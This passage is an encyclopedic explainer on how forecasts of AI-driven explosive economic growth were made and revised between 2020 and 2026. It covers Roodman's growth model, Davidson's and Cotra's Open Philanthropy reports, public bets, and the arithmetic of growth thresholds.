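# How forecasts of AI-driven explosive world growth were revised, 2020 to 2026

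## Growth thresholds and the ways a forecast date can move

Forecasts of AI-driven explosive growth are estimates of whether and when artificial intelligence will make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. Detailed forecasts date from 2020, when researchers at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, tried to work out how soon AI might transform the world and how much priority the risks deserved. Economists, AI research groups and users of forecasting websites have since given their own dates and probabilities, and many have revised them, some more than once.

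These forecasts concern gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It is the global equivalent of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). GWP currently grows by about 3 percent a year, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The world economy doubles roughly every 23 years at 3 percent growth and would double in less than three years at 30 percent.

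### Ten times faster than now

Much of the literature takes its definition of transformative AI from *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra counts AI as transformative if it affects the world's trajectory at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, and uses growth rates to quantify this. World output grew by about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and by about 1 percent a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, transformative AI is software that brings about another tenfold acceleration, from 2 or 3 percent a year to 20 or 30 percent.

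On the forecasting website Metaculus, the user nostramus copied the passage into a question, along with Cotra's accompanying rule of thumb that if someone develops such software in year Y, the world economy should more than double by year Y + 4. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra expressed the same idea as a doubling time of two and a half years instead of 25.

Cotra's definition of transformative AI assumes that people use the software "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". Software could therefore count as transformative even if regulators kept it out of hospitals and building sites and growth stayed at 3 percent. In a 2021 report on growth for Open Philanthropy, Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson dropped this assumption and restated the definition as AI that drives GWP to grow at 20 to 30 percent a year. Because Davidson's definition requires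 growth to actually rise, a probability estimated under Cotra's definition does not carry over to it.

Davidson's report also gave "explosive growth" its usual meaning, GWP growth of more than 30 percent in a year. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two allies made a bet with the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that used a different threshold. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which records the terms, sets it at 15 percent and applies it to American output per person rather than GWP. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses doublings instead. Christiano calls an AI transition slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson discusses this test in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023).

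On the question *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, Metaculus users forecast a 25 percent rise. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a program that can do whatever a human can.) On *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020), they forecast a much milder speed-up.

A common scale helps here. If output grows at a rate g each year, then after T years it stands at (1 + g)^T times its starting level. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

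T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Years to double | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 23.4 | roughly the present rate |
| 6 percent | 11.9 | Metaculus, as a ten-year average |
| 15 percent | 5.0 | *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* |
| 18.9 percent | 4.0 | Christiano's four-year doubling |
| 20 percent | 3.8 | Cotra, bottom of the range |
| 25 percent | 3.1 | Metaculus, for the delay after AGI |
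| 30 percent | 2.6 | Davidson's explosive growth; Cotra, top of the range |

These differences compound, so ten years of growth at 15 percent a year multiplies world output by about 4, and ten years at 30 percent by almost 14. Cotra's two phrasings also differ slightly, since doubling every 2.5 years requires growth of 32 percent a year, just above the top of the stated range.

Even careful people mix up the thresholds. In 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that growth would not reach 30 percent in any year before 2043. Yet in *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan argues that Barnett will probably lose because it would be absurd for world output to "more than double in a year". That would be growth of over 100 percent, more than three times what Barnett needs to win.

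The exact wording of that bet also matters. Barnett wins if real GWP "exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak value" for any single year. In ordinary times the previous peak is last year's output, so this means annual growth above 30 percent, but after a slump the condition is harder to meet. Barnett's question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, gives the example that if the highest GWP so far is $100 trillion, some later year has to exceed $130 trillion. If a war or pandemic cut output from $100 trillion to $75 trillion, and it returned to $100 trillion the next year, annual growth in the recovery year would be 33 percent. That would pass a plain 30 percent test, although the world would be no richer than before the slump. It would not satisfy the bet, which would require output to rise from the trough by more than 73 percent in one year.

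Moll and MacAskill adopted a similar rule so that a rebound like the one after Covid would not decide their bet. They compare each quarter with the highest quarter recorded at least a year earlier. Davidson also excludes recovery from disaster or war when using 5 percent growth as a sign that AI has begun to matter.

Small additions to a bet's terms can change the event being forecast. In a parallel bet with Ted Sanders, Barnett also wins if world energy consumption jumps 30 percent above its previous peak. If energy use surged and output did not, Barnett would collect from Sanders and pay Caplan.

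### When AI can do the work and when output shows it

A growth threshold defines what has to happen, but forecasters also differ over which moment they are dating. People often confuse three dates: when a transformative system becomes affordable to train, when it exists and people are using it, and when world output reflects it.

Cotra's model estimates the year in which an AI project could afford the computation needed to train a transformative model, according to a guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI. Cotra told Filan that this year was a proxy for the real date. The real date could be earlier if several specialised systems together transformed the economy before any one model could, or later if the money for computing was available but the data and training environments were not.

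In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a popular account of the method on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky told readers that they could roughly take Cotra's curve as the probability that transformative AI "is developed by the year in question", while noting that the report had more nuance. This simplification is reasonable for a summary, but because Cotra defines transformative AI by growth, readers could easily mistake the median, about 2050 in the original report, for the year when the world economy starts to double every few years, which the model does not estimate.

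Forecasters disagree about how soon growth would follow once training a transformative model becomes affordable. Marius Hobbhahn, who reworked Cotra's model with different inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, guessed that it would take zero to four years for engineers to build and train the model and for it to have a transformative economic impact. Earlier technologies took far longer. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity overtook steam as the main source of horsepower in the American economy only in 1920. Its largest effects on productivity took about 40 years to arrive. Forecasters also disagree about whether electricity is the right comparison for AI, which might do the work of installing itself.

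The capability date is when AI able to do a stated range of work first exists, or when someone could first afford to train it. The growth date is when world output first passes a stated threshold. The lag is the time between the two. It has to cover engineering, deployment and economic adjustment if the forecaster counts from when training becomes affordable, but less if the count begins when a working system exists.

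The lag between AI capabilities and their economic impact need not be constant either. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes how fast AI capabilities improve from how fast AI's impact grows, and argues that either can outpace the other. If regulation and safety concerns hold back adoption and then ease over several decades, fast progress in AI changes the economy slowly. If businesses adopt more capable systems with less delay, impact can grow faster than capability. Davidson treats GDP as a lagging indicator, and warns that economic signs might appear only long after AI has become dangerous.

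The growth date may also never come, because the capability date covers only a stated range of work, and that range may be too narrow. In his summary of the growth research, now on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Davidson says AI would have to replace human workers in most jobs before it could drive explosive growth, including frontier scientific research, starting new businesses, and running and upgrading factories. An AI system that only writes excellent software could meet a forecaster's definition of capability and still leave world growth in single digits.

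### Splitting a growth forecast in two

All of this fits into one formula. Write c for a possible capability date and t for the year a forecaster cares about. Then:

P(growth by t) = Σ P(capability arrives in c) × P(growth by t, given capability in c)

For each year c up to t, the forecaster multiplies the chance that capable AI arrives in that year by the chance that output then passes the threshold by year t, and adds up the results. The formula leaves out explosive growth that AI doesn't cause. Davidson thinks there are few other possible causes, including some radical form of biotechnology.

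Most public forecasts give a date for an AI capability but not the chance that explosive growth follows. Treating that date as a growth date assumes that growth is certain to follow. In late 2025, Metaculus users put the chance at 58 percent in *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), a question that allows 15 years for a year of 30 percent growth.

An example with invented numbers, which ignores the lag, shows why the split matters. A forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that capable AI arrives by 2040 and a 60 percent chance that explosive growth follows if it does. The growth forecast is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. Then AI progresses faster than expected, and the forecaster raises the chance of capability by 2040 to 80 percent, which raises the growth forecast to 48 percent. Later, after reading more economics, the forecaster decides that scarce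 labour and materials would hold output back, and lowers the chance that growth follows to 35 percent. The growth forecast falls to 0.8 × 0.35, or 28 percent.

The forecaster had become much more confident about AI and much less confident about its economic effect. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the growth forecast alone shows only a move from 30 percent to 28 percent. If the AI news is counted first, it adds 18 points and the economics then takes away 20. If the economics is counted first, it takes away 12.5 points and the AI news then adds 10.5. The total is the same, but the split depends on the order, which is a reason to distrust precise statements about how much each factor contributed to a revision, even when both are known.

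With the lag included, the chance of explosive growth by a given date can rise even if the chance of capability by that date does not. Suppose the chance that capability arrives is 30 percent in 2030, 20 percent in 2035 and 30 percent in 2039, which again makes 80 percent by 2040. Suppose also that explosive growth has a 60 percent chance of following within ten years, 40 percent within five and 5 percent within one. The chance of explosive growth by 2040 is then 18 + 8 + 1.5, or 27.5 percent. If the 2039 portion moves forward to 2035, the chance of capability by 2040 is still 80 percent, but the chance of explosive growth rises to 38 percent because the economy has more time to respond.

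### Why a forecast moves

Forecasters revise for four reasons. One is capability evidence, or news about what AI can do, what it costs to train, or how fast either is changing. For example, Hobbhahn's version of Cotra's model changes only a few inputs, including how long better algorithms take to halve the computation needed. Cotra's estimate was 2 to 3.5 years, and Hobbhahn's is 1.3 to 1.6. Such evidence mainly moves the capability date, but it can also raise the estimated chance that growth follows, for instance if AI turns out to be good at running factories.

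An economic assumption is a belief about how output would respond once the AI exists. In the growth model behind Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, an unlimited supply of thinking by machines raises GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. A modeller who loosened that limit would get more growth from the same AI. Caplan's case against Barnett is also largely economic. It rests on bottlenecks, above all political ones such as a decade's wait for building permits, so it would still hold after a good deal of progress in AI.

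A forecaster who moves from a 30 percent growth threshold to 15 percent, or from world output to American output per person, can report a new date without having changed their mind. Differing definitions also make it hard to compare forecasts by different people. In a comment on Barnett's essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, one reader compared two probabilities of transformative AI before 2030, about 28 percent from an aggressive run of Davidson's model and 2 percent from Barnett. The commenter then noticed that the model concerned AI able to automate everything, while Barnett's "transformative" might require less. If so, the disagreement was larger than the gap between the two numbers, because Barnett had given the smaller probability to the easier event.

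The remaining cause is a model correction, where an author fixes an error in the calculation. For example, if a program counted the same improvement in algorithms twice, fixing it will make the forecast date later, even though neither the world nor the author's beliefs about it have changed. Readers can easily mistake corrections for news, particularly when an author publishes them with new data.

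A forecasting platform's published number combines the forecasts of whoever participates, so it can move when newcomers arrive or regulars stop updating, even if no individual has revised a forecast. It can also depend heavily on which crowd is forecasting. Manifold's traders gave the event that will settle Caplan's bet a 45 percent chance in mid-2025, while the forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* have put Barnett's chance at about 15 percent.

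## Forecasts from the long history of economic growth

Some of the earliest forecasts of explosive growth extrapolated from economic history and treated AI as little more than a likely cause of the growth they projected. Growth of 30 percent a year looks less absurd against the past ten thousand years than against the past century, when output per person in the richest economies rose by about 2 percent a year. As Tom Davidson points out in the 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, world growth took thousands of years to climb from 0.03 percent a year to 0.3 percent, and only a few hundred more to reach 3 percent. Extending that pattern gives another tenfold rise, to 30 percent, within a few decades, without using any evidence about progress in AI.

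### Why growth rises with size

David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned this pattern into a statistical model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The paper introduces the model with a toy economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. People consume part of the output and invest the rest in all four inputs, including by raising more children.

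Suppose an economy starts with one unit of output and one unit of each input. If it doubles its labour, capital and skills over a generation, it has in effect built a second copy of itself, so output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, meaning know-how, output doubles again, to four units, because every factory can use the same idea at once, whereas a machine can serve only one. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from two units to six, and output grows by a factor of 3 × 3, from 4 to 36. This ninefold growth follows fourfold growth in the first generation.

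Standard growth models don't accelerate like this because they leave out some of the feedback from output to inputs. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, technology and the labour force grow at rates the modeller sets, however rich the economy becomes. Roodman found that when output feeds back into every input, steady growth almost never happens, and the inputs instead either dwindle or accelerate towards infinity.

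Nobody knows how much technology or capital existed in 5000 BCE, so the version that Roodman fitted to history tracks only GWP. Without its terms for depreciation and random shocks, the equation in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is GWP, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth. If B were zero, growth would stay the same forever. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent (2^0.55 = 1.46). Each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date:

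years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

At 7 percent growth, roughly what the equation gives for 2020, that is 26 years.

Roodman then added random shocks to the model at every instant to represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, using mathematics that economists use to price stock options. A shock has lasting effects, because an economy that shrinks also grows more slowly afterwards. In one batch of 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, one economy takes off by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE. For the forecast, Roodman simulated 10,000 paths from actual 2019 output, varying the equation's constants slightly between them to reflect uncertainty about their values.

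### Three dates from one set of curves

World output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the paths, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063. Growth passes 30 percent a little earlier, with a 50 percent chance by 2043 and an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065, according to Davidson's report.

The model leaves out the limits of energy and natural resources, and Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. When Roodman added a stock of resources that production uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed. Roodman took the infinities in the original model as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could grow or shrink sharply, with AI the most plausible cause of rapid growth.

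The choice of data affects the estimate a good deal. The 2047 estimate uses one figure per decade after 1950. Roodman got 2073 with annual figures, and a median of 2041 with decade figures in a series that starts a million years ago. He preferred 2047 only "mildly", partly because year-to-year ups and downs can hide a long-run tendency to accelerate. Errors in the ancient figures matter less. Shrinking the oldest estimates by a factor of 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, moved the median only to 2050.

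Daniel Kokotajlo, then working with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, used a ruler on Roodman's chart to translate its curves into Cotra's terms. On the median path, world output doubles between about 2037 and 2040. Cotra's rule of thumb is that output doubles within four years of the arrival of transformative AI, which puts the arrival at about 2037. The faster paths suggested a 10 percent chance of arrival by 2027 and 20 percent by 2030, though Kokotajlo called this step perhaps too hasty.

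The years 2037, 2043 and 2047 are therefore one forecast at three thresholds. Kokotajlo advised against using any of them to predict AI, because Cotra's model draws on more relevant evidence. Kokotajlo saw the exercise mainly as an answer to people who say that transformative AI would contradict economic history, and thought that anyone using the growth model should make its median much later and widen its range.

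### Why the date keeps slipping

Forecasts of this kind have a poor record. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. They were evidently joking about the doomsday date, but the curve fit the data. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

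Roodman tested the newer model by fitting it only to the data before a given year and comparing the simulated paths with what came next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The industrial revolution was faster than earlier history implied. In recent decades, output has instead been low relative to the simulated paths, a pattern that Roodman dates from 1960 and Kokotajlo from about 1970. If the model were right, the percentiles would scatter evenly, so long runs of high or low ones suggest that it leaves out something important.

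One of Roodman's robustness checks cut off the data in 2000 and gave 2031 as the median year for infinite output. With data to 2019, the median was 2047, so nineteen more years of data pushed the date sixteen years later. A version that used the economist Brad De Long's estimates of early output, also cut off in 2000, gave 2022.

The slippage follows from the equation. Suppose the explosion is 28 years away and the world economy grows by an ordinary 3 percent in a year. The higher output divides the remaining wait by 1.03^0.55, which shortens it by about 1.6 percent, or less than six months. Because a full year has passed, the predicted date moves more than half a year later. Refitting the equation adds to the delay, because the slow year also lowers the estimate of B or s. The two effects contributed about equally to the slip from 2031 to 2047. If Roodman had kept the equation fitted to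 data up to 2000, actual growth since then would have moved the date to about 2039 or 2040, and refitting accounts for the rest.

World economic growth would be above 8 percent by 2026 if output followed a smooth curve that reached infinity in 2047. The World Bank projects 2.5 percent for 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

These changes in the forecast come entirely from output statistics, because GWP is the model's only input. Even a machine that could do every human job would not change the forecast until it had raised measured output.

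### Labour that output can buy

Davidson examined Roodman's model closely while writing the 2021 report and came to discount its dates for two main reasons. The first is that Roodman's equation implicitly assumes that extra output still increases the population, which in turn increases output. Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Labour was accumulable for most of history, because extra food meant more surviving children, who grew up to produce more goods and ideas. Around 1880 the richest countries went through the demographic transition, and families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output still led to more machines and research, but no longer to more people. Davidson thinks this is probably why growth stopped accelerating.

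The second reason is the starting growth rate. The equation calculates growth from the size of the economy, which gave about 7 percent for 2020, when the recent average was about 3.5 percent. Growth has to double about twice to get from 7 percent to 30 percent but about three times from 3.5 percent, and the early doublings take the longest. An alternative in Davidson's report keeps the accelerating mechanism but starts from actual growth, which delays explosive growth by about 40 years. When Davidson started from 2 percent, the growth rate of the richest economies, the median date moved to 2110 or later. These changes in economic assumptions moved the date by more than most AI news could.

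Davidson's case for explosive growth depends on AI restoring the feedback loop. If AI systems can do any task a worker can, and more cheaply, total labour is human labour plus AI labour. A society can spend its profits on more computers and robots, whereas it can't turn them into adult workers at will. These machines produce more output and more ideas, which pay for still more machines. Investment can then increase the supply of labour again, and for plausible parameter values many standard growth models predict accelerating growth, including models designed to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century.

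The argument can hold even if each advance needs more research than the last, as the evidence suggests, because the research workforce would grow with output instead of with the birth rate. But it requires very broad automation. In some of the models, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and growth stays high only if automation continues or becomes complete.

The weight this deserves depends partly on whether the loop drove growth in the past. Davidson cites work by the economist Michael Kremer on five regions that were isolated from one another for millennia. Their technology levels in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE, as expected if more people produce more ideas. But five regions is a small sample, and most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a one-off transformation around the industrial revolution. The high readings in Roodman's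 own test support that view. If growth jumped once for reasons unrelated to the loop, the case for a second jump is weaker, though Davidson replies that a sceptic would still have to explain why there won't be another.

### The probabilities

Davidson's report gives two probabilities for explosive growth by 2100. The one in the conclusion, more than 10 percent, is a lower bound. Davidson got it by multiplying a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth follows if it does. His actual estimate, about 30 percent, is in an appendix. The two figures are consistent, but quoting only the first makes Davidson sound far more doubtful than he was.

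The estimate has a separate term for AI, so it can be updated on AI news in a way that Roodman's can't. The report gives Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2100 as about 80 percent. Replacing the 30 percent minimum with that figure would raise the product from 10 percent to about 27 percent without changing the economic assumptions.

If AI falls short, Davidson expects growth to slow, because population growth is falling and ideas are getting harder to find. Davidson therefore sees a large chance of stagnation as well as a chance of explosive growth, and thinks growth near the average of the two is unlikely.

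Davidson also thought explosive growth unlikely before about 2040. The economist William Nordhaus had devised seven tests for signs of approaching explosive growth in American data such as productivity, wages and investment. Five showed no movement towards it. The other two showed movement so slow that a simple extrapolation reached explosive growth only around 2100. However, the data ran only to about 2014, and Davidson noted that fast growth in machine learning might be an early sign that would not show up in such broad statistics.

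Most economists would have put the probability lower. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, every expert was at least 90 percent sure that growth in output per person would average less than 5 percent a year to 2100. The organisers had shown them growth rates only since 1900 and had not asked about extreme outcomes or AI, so the survey is weak evidence about what they would say after hearing the argument.

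Davidson answered the objection that 30 percent growth is far outside anything on record by arguing that the same reasoning would have ruled out the 3 percent growth of 1900. Davidson took more seriously the possibility that a few tasks or materials would hold everything else back, but thought this less than 50 percent likely to prevent 30 percent growth.

### Growth in what?

The economist Anton Korinek reviewed a draft, and his first reaction in *Comments on GWP Growth* was to ask "growth in what?" GDP counts final goods, meaning what people consume and businesses invest in. A server farm counts as investment, but much of what an AI system uses daily, such as energy and maintenance, counts as an intermediate good and adds nothing to GDP on its own.

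Korinek imagines an island of humans who sell oil to an island of AIs and buy services from them. The AIs' technology doubles every year. Their services amaze the humans but are only a small part of what the humans buy, and the price of energy keeps rising because the AIs need it too. Human GDP grows modestly, while a GDP calculated by the AIs would almost double each year. Korinek considers an AI take-off with a relatively stagnant human economy one of the central scenarios, and thinks measured human output could even fall.

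This objection is harder to answer in a growth forecast than scepticism about AI. In Korinek's scenario, AI reaches the forecast capabilities and nothing holds the AI economy back, yet measured growth may never become explosive. Davidson added replies to several of Korinek's comments but not to this one, and the published report still defines explosive growth by GWP. Roodman had raised the same issue from the other direction, suggesting that if AIs kept the accounts a century from now, they might include the welfare of artificial minds in GWP.

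Korinek also distrusted extrapolation. Organisms on Earth stayed microscopic for billions of years and then grew rapidly in size, up to the dinosaurs. Extending that curve would have predicted animals tall enough to touch the moon. Economic growth over the past few millennia might likewise come from several unrelated processes that happen to look like one curve. Korinek would put some weight on steady growth, some on accelerating growth, and a significant amount on neither pattern holding. Davidson agreed and changed the report to say that all the models may omit important forces.

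Davidson also asked whether the models that predict explosive growth become trustworthy only once something close to transformative AI already exists. Korinek thought so, which means that the models can't predict when it will arrive. A slow, steady rise in how easily technology replaces labour would be a useful warning sign, but Korinek saw no clear evidence of one in the data. On Korinek's advice, Davidson broadened the argument from labour to all accumulable inputs, meaning those that output can buy. The broader argument depends on whether doubling all these inputs more than doubles output. AI could make that happen whether economists class it as labour or as capital.

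Neither Roodman nor Davidson appears to have revised a growth probability since. Roodman's technical paper appeared in an online archive in May 2026, and an economics database lists it as Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. But the text is dated June 15, 2020, the data end in 2019 and the median is still 2047. If world output has grown by about 3 percent a year since then, the same equation would now give about 2051, even without refitting. Davidson's latest known figure is the 30 percent from 2021. His 2023 model addresses a different question, how quickly AI takes over tasks.

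## Forecasts from training compute: Cotra's revisions

Cotra's 2020 report bases its forecast mainly on the brain's computing power, the price of chips, the quality of algorithms and the size of research budgets, whereas Roodman's date changes only when new output statistics arrive. News about AI can therefore move Cotra's date by decades, while a slow year for the world economy has little effect. Cotra has since revised the forecast several times, changing both the date and the event she is forecasting.

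### What it would cost to train a transformative model

In the 1990s Ray Kurzweil and other futurists estimated the brain's computing power, extrapolated the falling price of computation, and predicted human-level AI for the year when that much power would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Most of their dates fell between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that these forecasts were too early because a computer as powerful as a brain is little use without the right program, and finding the program is expensive. Her report includes the cost of finding it, which for today's AI is the cost of training.

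The calculation starts from an estimate by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith that the brain performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) each second. Each synapse fires roughly once a second and does the equivalent of one to ten operations each time. Neurons may also do complicated internal processing, but there are about a thousand times fewer of them than synapses, so Carlsmith's central estimate assumes that this processing adds little. The estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of about 100.

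Cotra then estimated the size of a transformative AI model relative to a brain. The model might be ten times smaller, because it would not have to match a person at everything. But human designs tend to be worse than nature's, as cameras are worse than eyes, so Cotra multiplied the size by about a hundred. This gave a model ten times the size of a brain, running at 10^16 operations a second.

The cost of training it depends heavily on what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, meaning how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model that predicts the next word finds out at once. A model playing the video game StarCraft finds out after about ten minutes, and one attempting a hard mathematics problem might need an hour. Each such attempt is one data point, so:

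training computation = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

Training takes about 7 × 10^30 operations at 10^16 operations a second, 32 seconds per data point and 22 trillion data points (the report's median). Cotra's round figure for short horizons is 10^31. If each data point took a year instead, the total would be a million times larger, which accounts for six of the seven orders of magnitude between her short-horizon figure and her long-horizon figure of 10^38.

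Short, medium and long horizons are three of the report's six "anchors", or ways of estimating the computation required. Two others ignore the model's size and count the operations performed by nervous systems. A human brain performs 10^24 operations in 30 years, or about a billion seconds. The nervous systems of all our ancestors, going back to the first animals with neurons more than a billion years ago, performed around 10^41. The sixth anchor assumes a model with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. With the uncertainty inside each anchor included, the estimates span about 22 factors of ten.

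Cotra called weighting the anchors the most subjective part of the exercise. She gave less weight to the lifetime anchor because AI models have always needed more practice than people to learn the same task, and to the genome anchor because researchers rarely build anything like it. She also lowered the probability that training was already cheap, because she thought somebody would almost certainly have done it if it cost $1 million. Weighting the anchors equally gave a similar median but quite different probabilities for the first five or ten years. Most critics disputed the weights. Some thought a human lifetime's worth of computation would be enough, while others thought training would need at least as much as evolution used.

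### When a project could pay for it

In the report, Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020, so a training run of 10^31 operations would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world produced that year. She expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the number of operations needed every 2 to 3.5 years.

If both halve every 2.5 years, the cost of training falls fourfold in that time. If the richest AI project will spend $100 billion, it could afford 10^31 operations' worth of training in about 2032, and 10^38 in about 2061. Almost all of that 29-year gap comes from the horizon length, about which Cotra had very little evidence. Her actual model also lets budgets grow and limits how far algorithms can improve, but she finds the dates in the same way, by calculating when a project could first afford the training required.

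Cotra's weighted combination of the anchors gave about a 15 percent chance that a project could afford the training by 2036 and about an 80 percent chance by 2100, with a median near 2050. Growth enters the forecast only through the choice of model to train, one that would have doubled the economy within a couple of years if someone had released it in 2020.

Filan asked whether a training run that large might itself take many years. Cotra thought developers could probably avoid this by processing enough data in parallel if horizons were short or medium, but that long horizons might add a delay, which would push the latest dates even later. She did not try to model regulation or other outside events that might halt AI research.

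The same framework can produce very different forecasts depending on the inputs chosen. One forecaster recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, replacing each input with a value he found more plausible, and getting a median of around 2030, 20 years earlier than Cotra's.

### The 2022 revision

Two years later, Cotra's own probabilities for transformative AI were 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. The odds of its arrival by 2036 had roughly tripled, from 15:85 to 35:65, while the odds for 2050 had risen by half, from 50:50 to 60:40.

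Cotra gave seven reasons for moving the date earlier, roughly in order of importance. The first was that the model would not need to do as much as she had thought. In 2020 she had pictured a model able to do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would probably be enough to automate most of the work in AI research and engineering. One field should be easier to automate than all of them, so the model could be smaller.

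The second reason followed from the first. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model would need to learn difficult new skills quickly, as people do, and that teaching it to do so would require long training tasks that use a lot of compute. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that the compute required was falling. But a model that speeds up AI research might not need this ability. It could mostly write code, for which developers have enormous amounts of training data, and learn from short tasks.

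Next, Cotra gave separate weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. Even her short-horizon anchor had assumed an average of about 32 seconds per data point, compared with about one second for a language model, so this option needed around 30 times less training compute. Fourth, the 2020 report had extended past trends in chips and algorithms without accounting for the extra research spending that profitable AI would attract, or for the research that early systems could do themselves. This is partly an economic assumption, though it concerns investment in AI and not how the wider economy responds to it.

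Only the fifth and sixth reasons were new evidence about what AI could do. One was that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had kept improving with scale when it might have stalled. Cotra had mostly expected this, so she gave it little weight. The other was that progress on some benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) had been faster than forecasters predicted, and she was unsure how much this should matter.

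The last reason was that Cotra had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply to nearly ten. At her projected rate, hardware would take about eight years to improve that much. Correcting this moves the date by less than eight years because algorithms and budgets improve as well. If cost falls fourfold every 2.5 years, as assumed above, each date becomes about four years earlier.

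Cotra did not say how much each of the seven reasons contributed to the ten-year change in the median, but her ranking shows that most of it came from rethinking what a transformative model would have to do and how to train it. News about AI contributed less. None of the reasons was a new measurement of algorithmic progress, although the report turned out to have greatly underestimated its pace.

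Two things pushed Cotra's forecast in the other direction. One was her surprise that companies had not done more to commercialise language models, for example as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping. The other was the Chinchilla result, a finding by DeepMind researchers that developers should train models on more data for their size than earlier work had suggested.

Some readers found the second of these baffling. The result showed how to get better performance from the same computation, which ought to bring advanced AI closer. In Cotra's framework it moved the date later, because she set the model's size by comparison with the brain and then estimated how much data a model of that size would need. The result raised that estimate, and so raised the computation needed for training. One reader thought that a framework which turned more efficient training into a later date deserved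 less weight. That seems right, at least for a forecaster who already has AI systems to measure.

Others questioned why the new forecast implied a 15 percent chance of transformative AI in the four years from 2036 to 2040, but only 10 percent in the next decade. Cotra replied that the rapid growth in spending on AI could not last. If transformative AI hadn't arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, she argued, projects would already be spending tens of billions of dollars and would struggle to keep increasing their budgets, so each further year would add less to the probability. Readers accepted the reasoning but doubted that anyone could know the slowdown would come so close to 2040.

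Cotra also worried that bias had led her to revise her forecast too little or too much. A large change would make her 2020 forecast look worse, which might have made her reluctant to make one. But most people around her already expected AI soon, so she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, even though most economists would have said they were.

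According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the disputed assumptions in Cotra's report have held up better than its critics' alternatives, but its original forecast, centred on the 2050s, is no longer plausible.

### Whether 2040 was still a date for growth

In 2022, Cotra kept the 2020 definition of transformative AI but changed her mind about what would satisfy it. She had previously imagined AI that automates science in general, in effect adding a huge number of scientists and making technology advance faster and faster. In her revised view, AI would first automate AI research, producing much better AI that would then automate science.

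In Cotra's simplified example, people need ten more years to work out how to build an AI scientist, but only one if they suddenly have AI developers that make the field progress ten times faster. On that view, automating AI research would change the world almost as soon as automating science would, so the date for one can be used for the other.

The argument is plausible, but it puts more steps between the forecast date and any growth in output. In 2020, Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a model that could transform the economy directly. In the 2022 revision, the first system to meet the definition might be good at little besides AI research, and growth would depend on its successors. Anyone who doubts that those successors would arrive quickly, or that better science would soon lead to more factories, can accept 2040 as the date of the first system and still expect explosive growth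 much later or never. Of the four causes of revision, this is closest to a changed definition, although the definition's wording stayed the same.

Some of Cotra's readers doubted the first step. One argued that AI research is limited more by computing power than by people. In this reader's view, the benchmark results that had impressed Cotra came mostly from running simple, familiar techniques at a very large scale, and removing the humans would not make the computers any faster. Another agreed that AI could search through small changes to existing methods, but saw no reason to think this would lead to systems able to automate the rest of science.

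### Milestones that no longer mention growth

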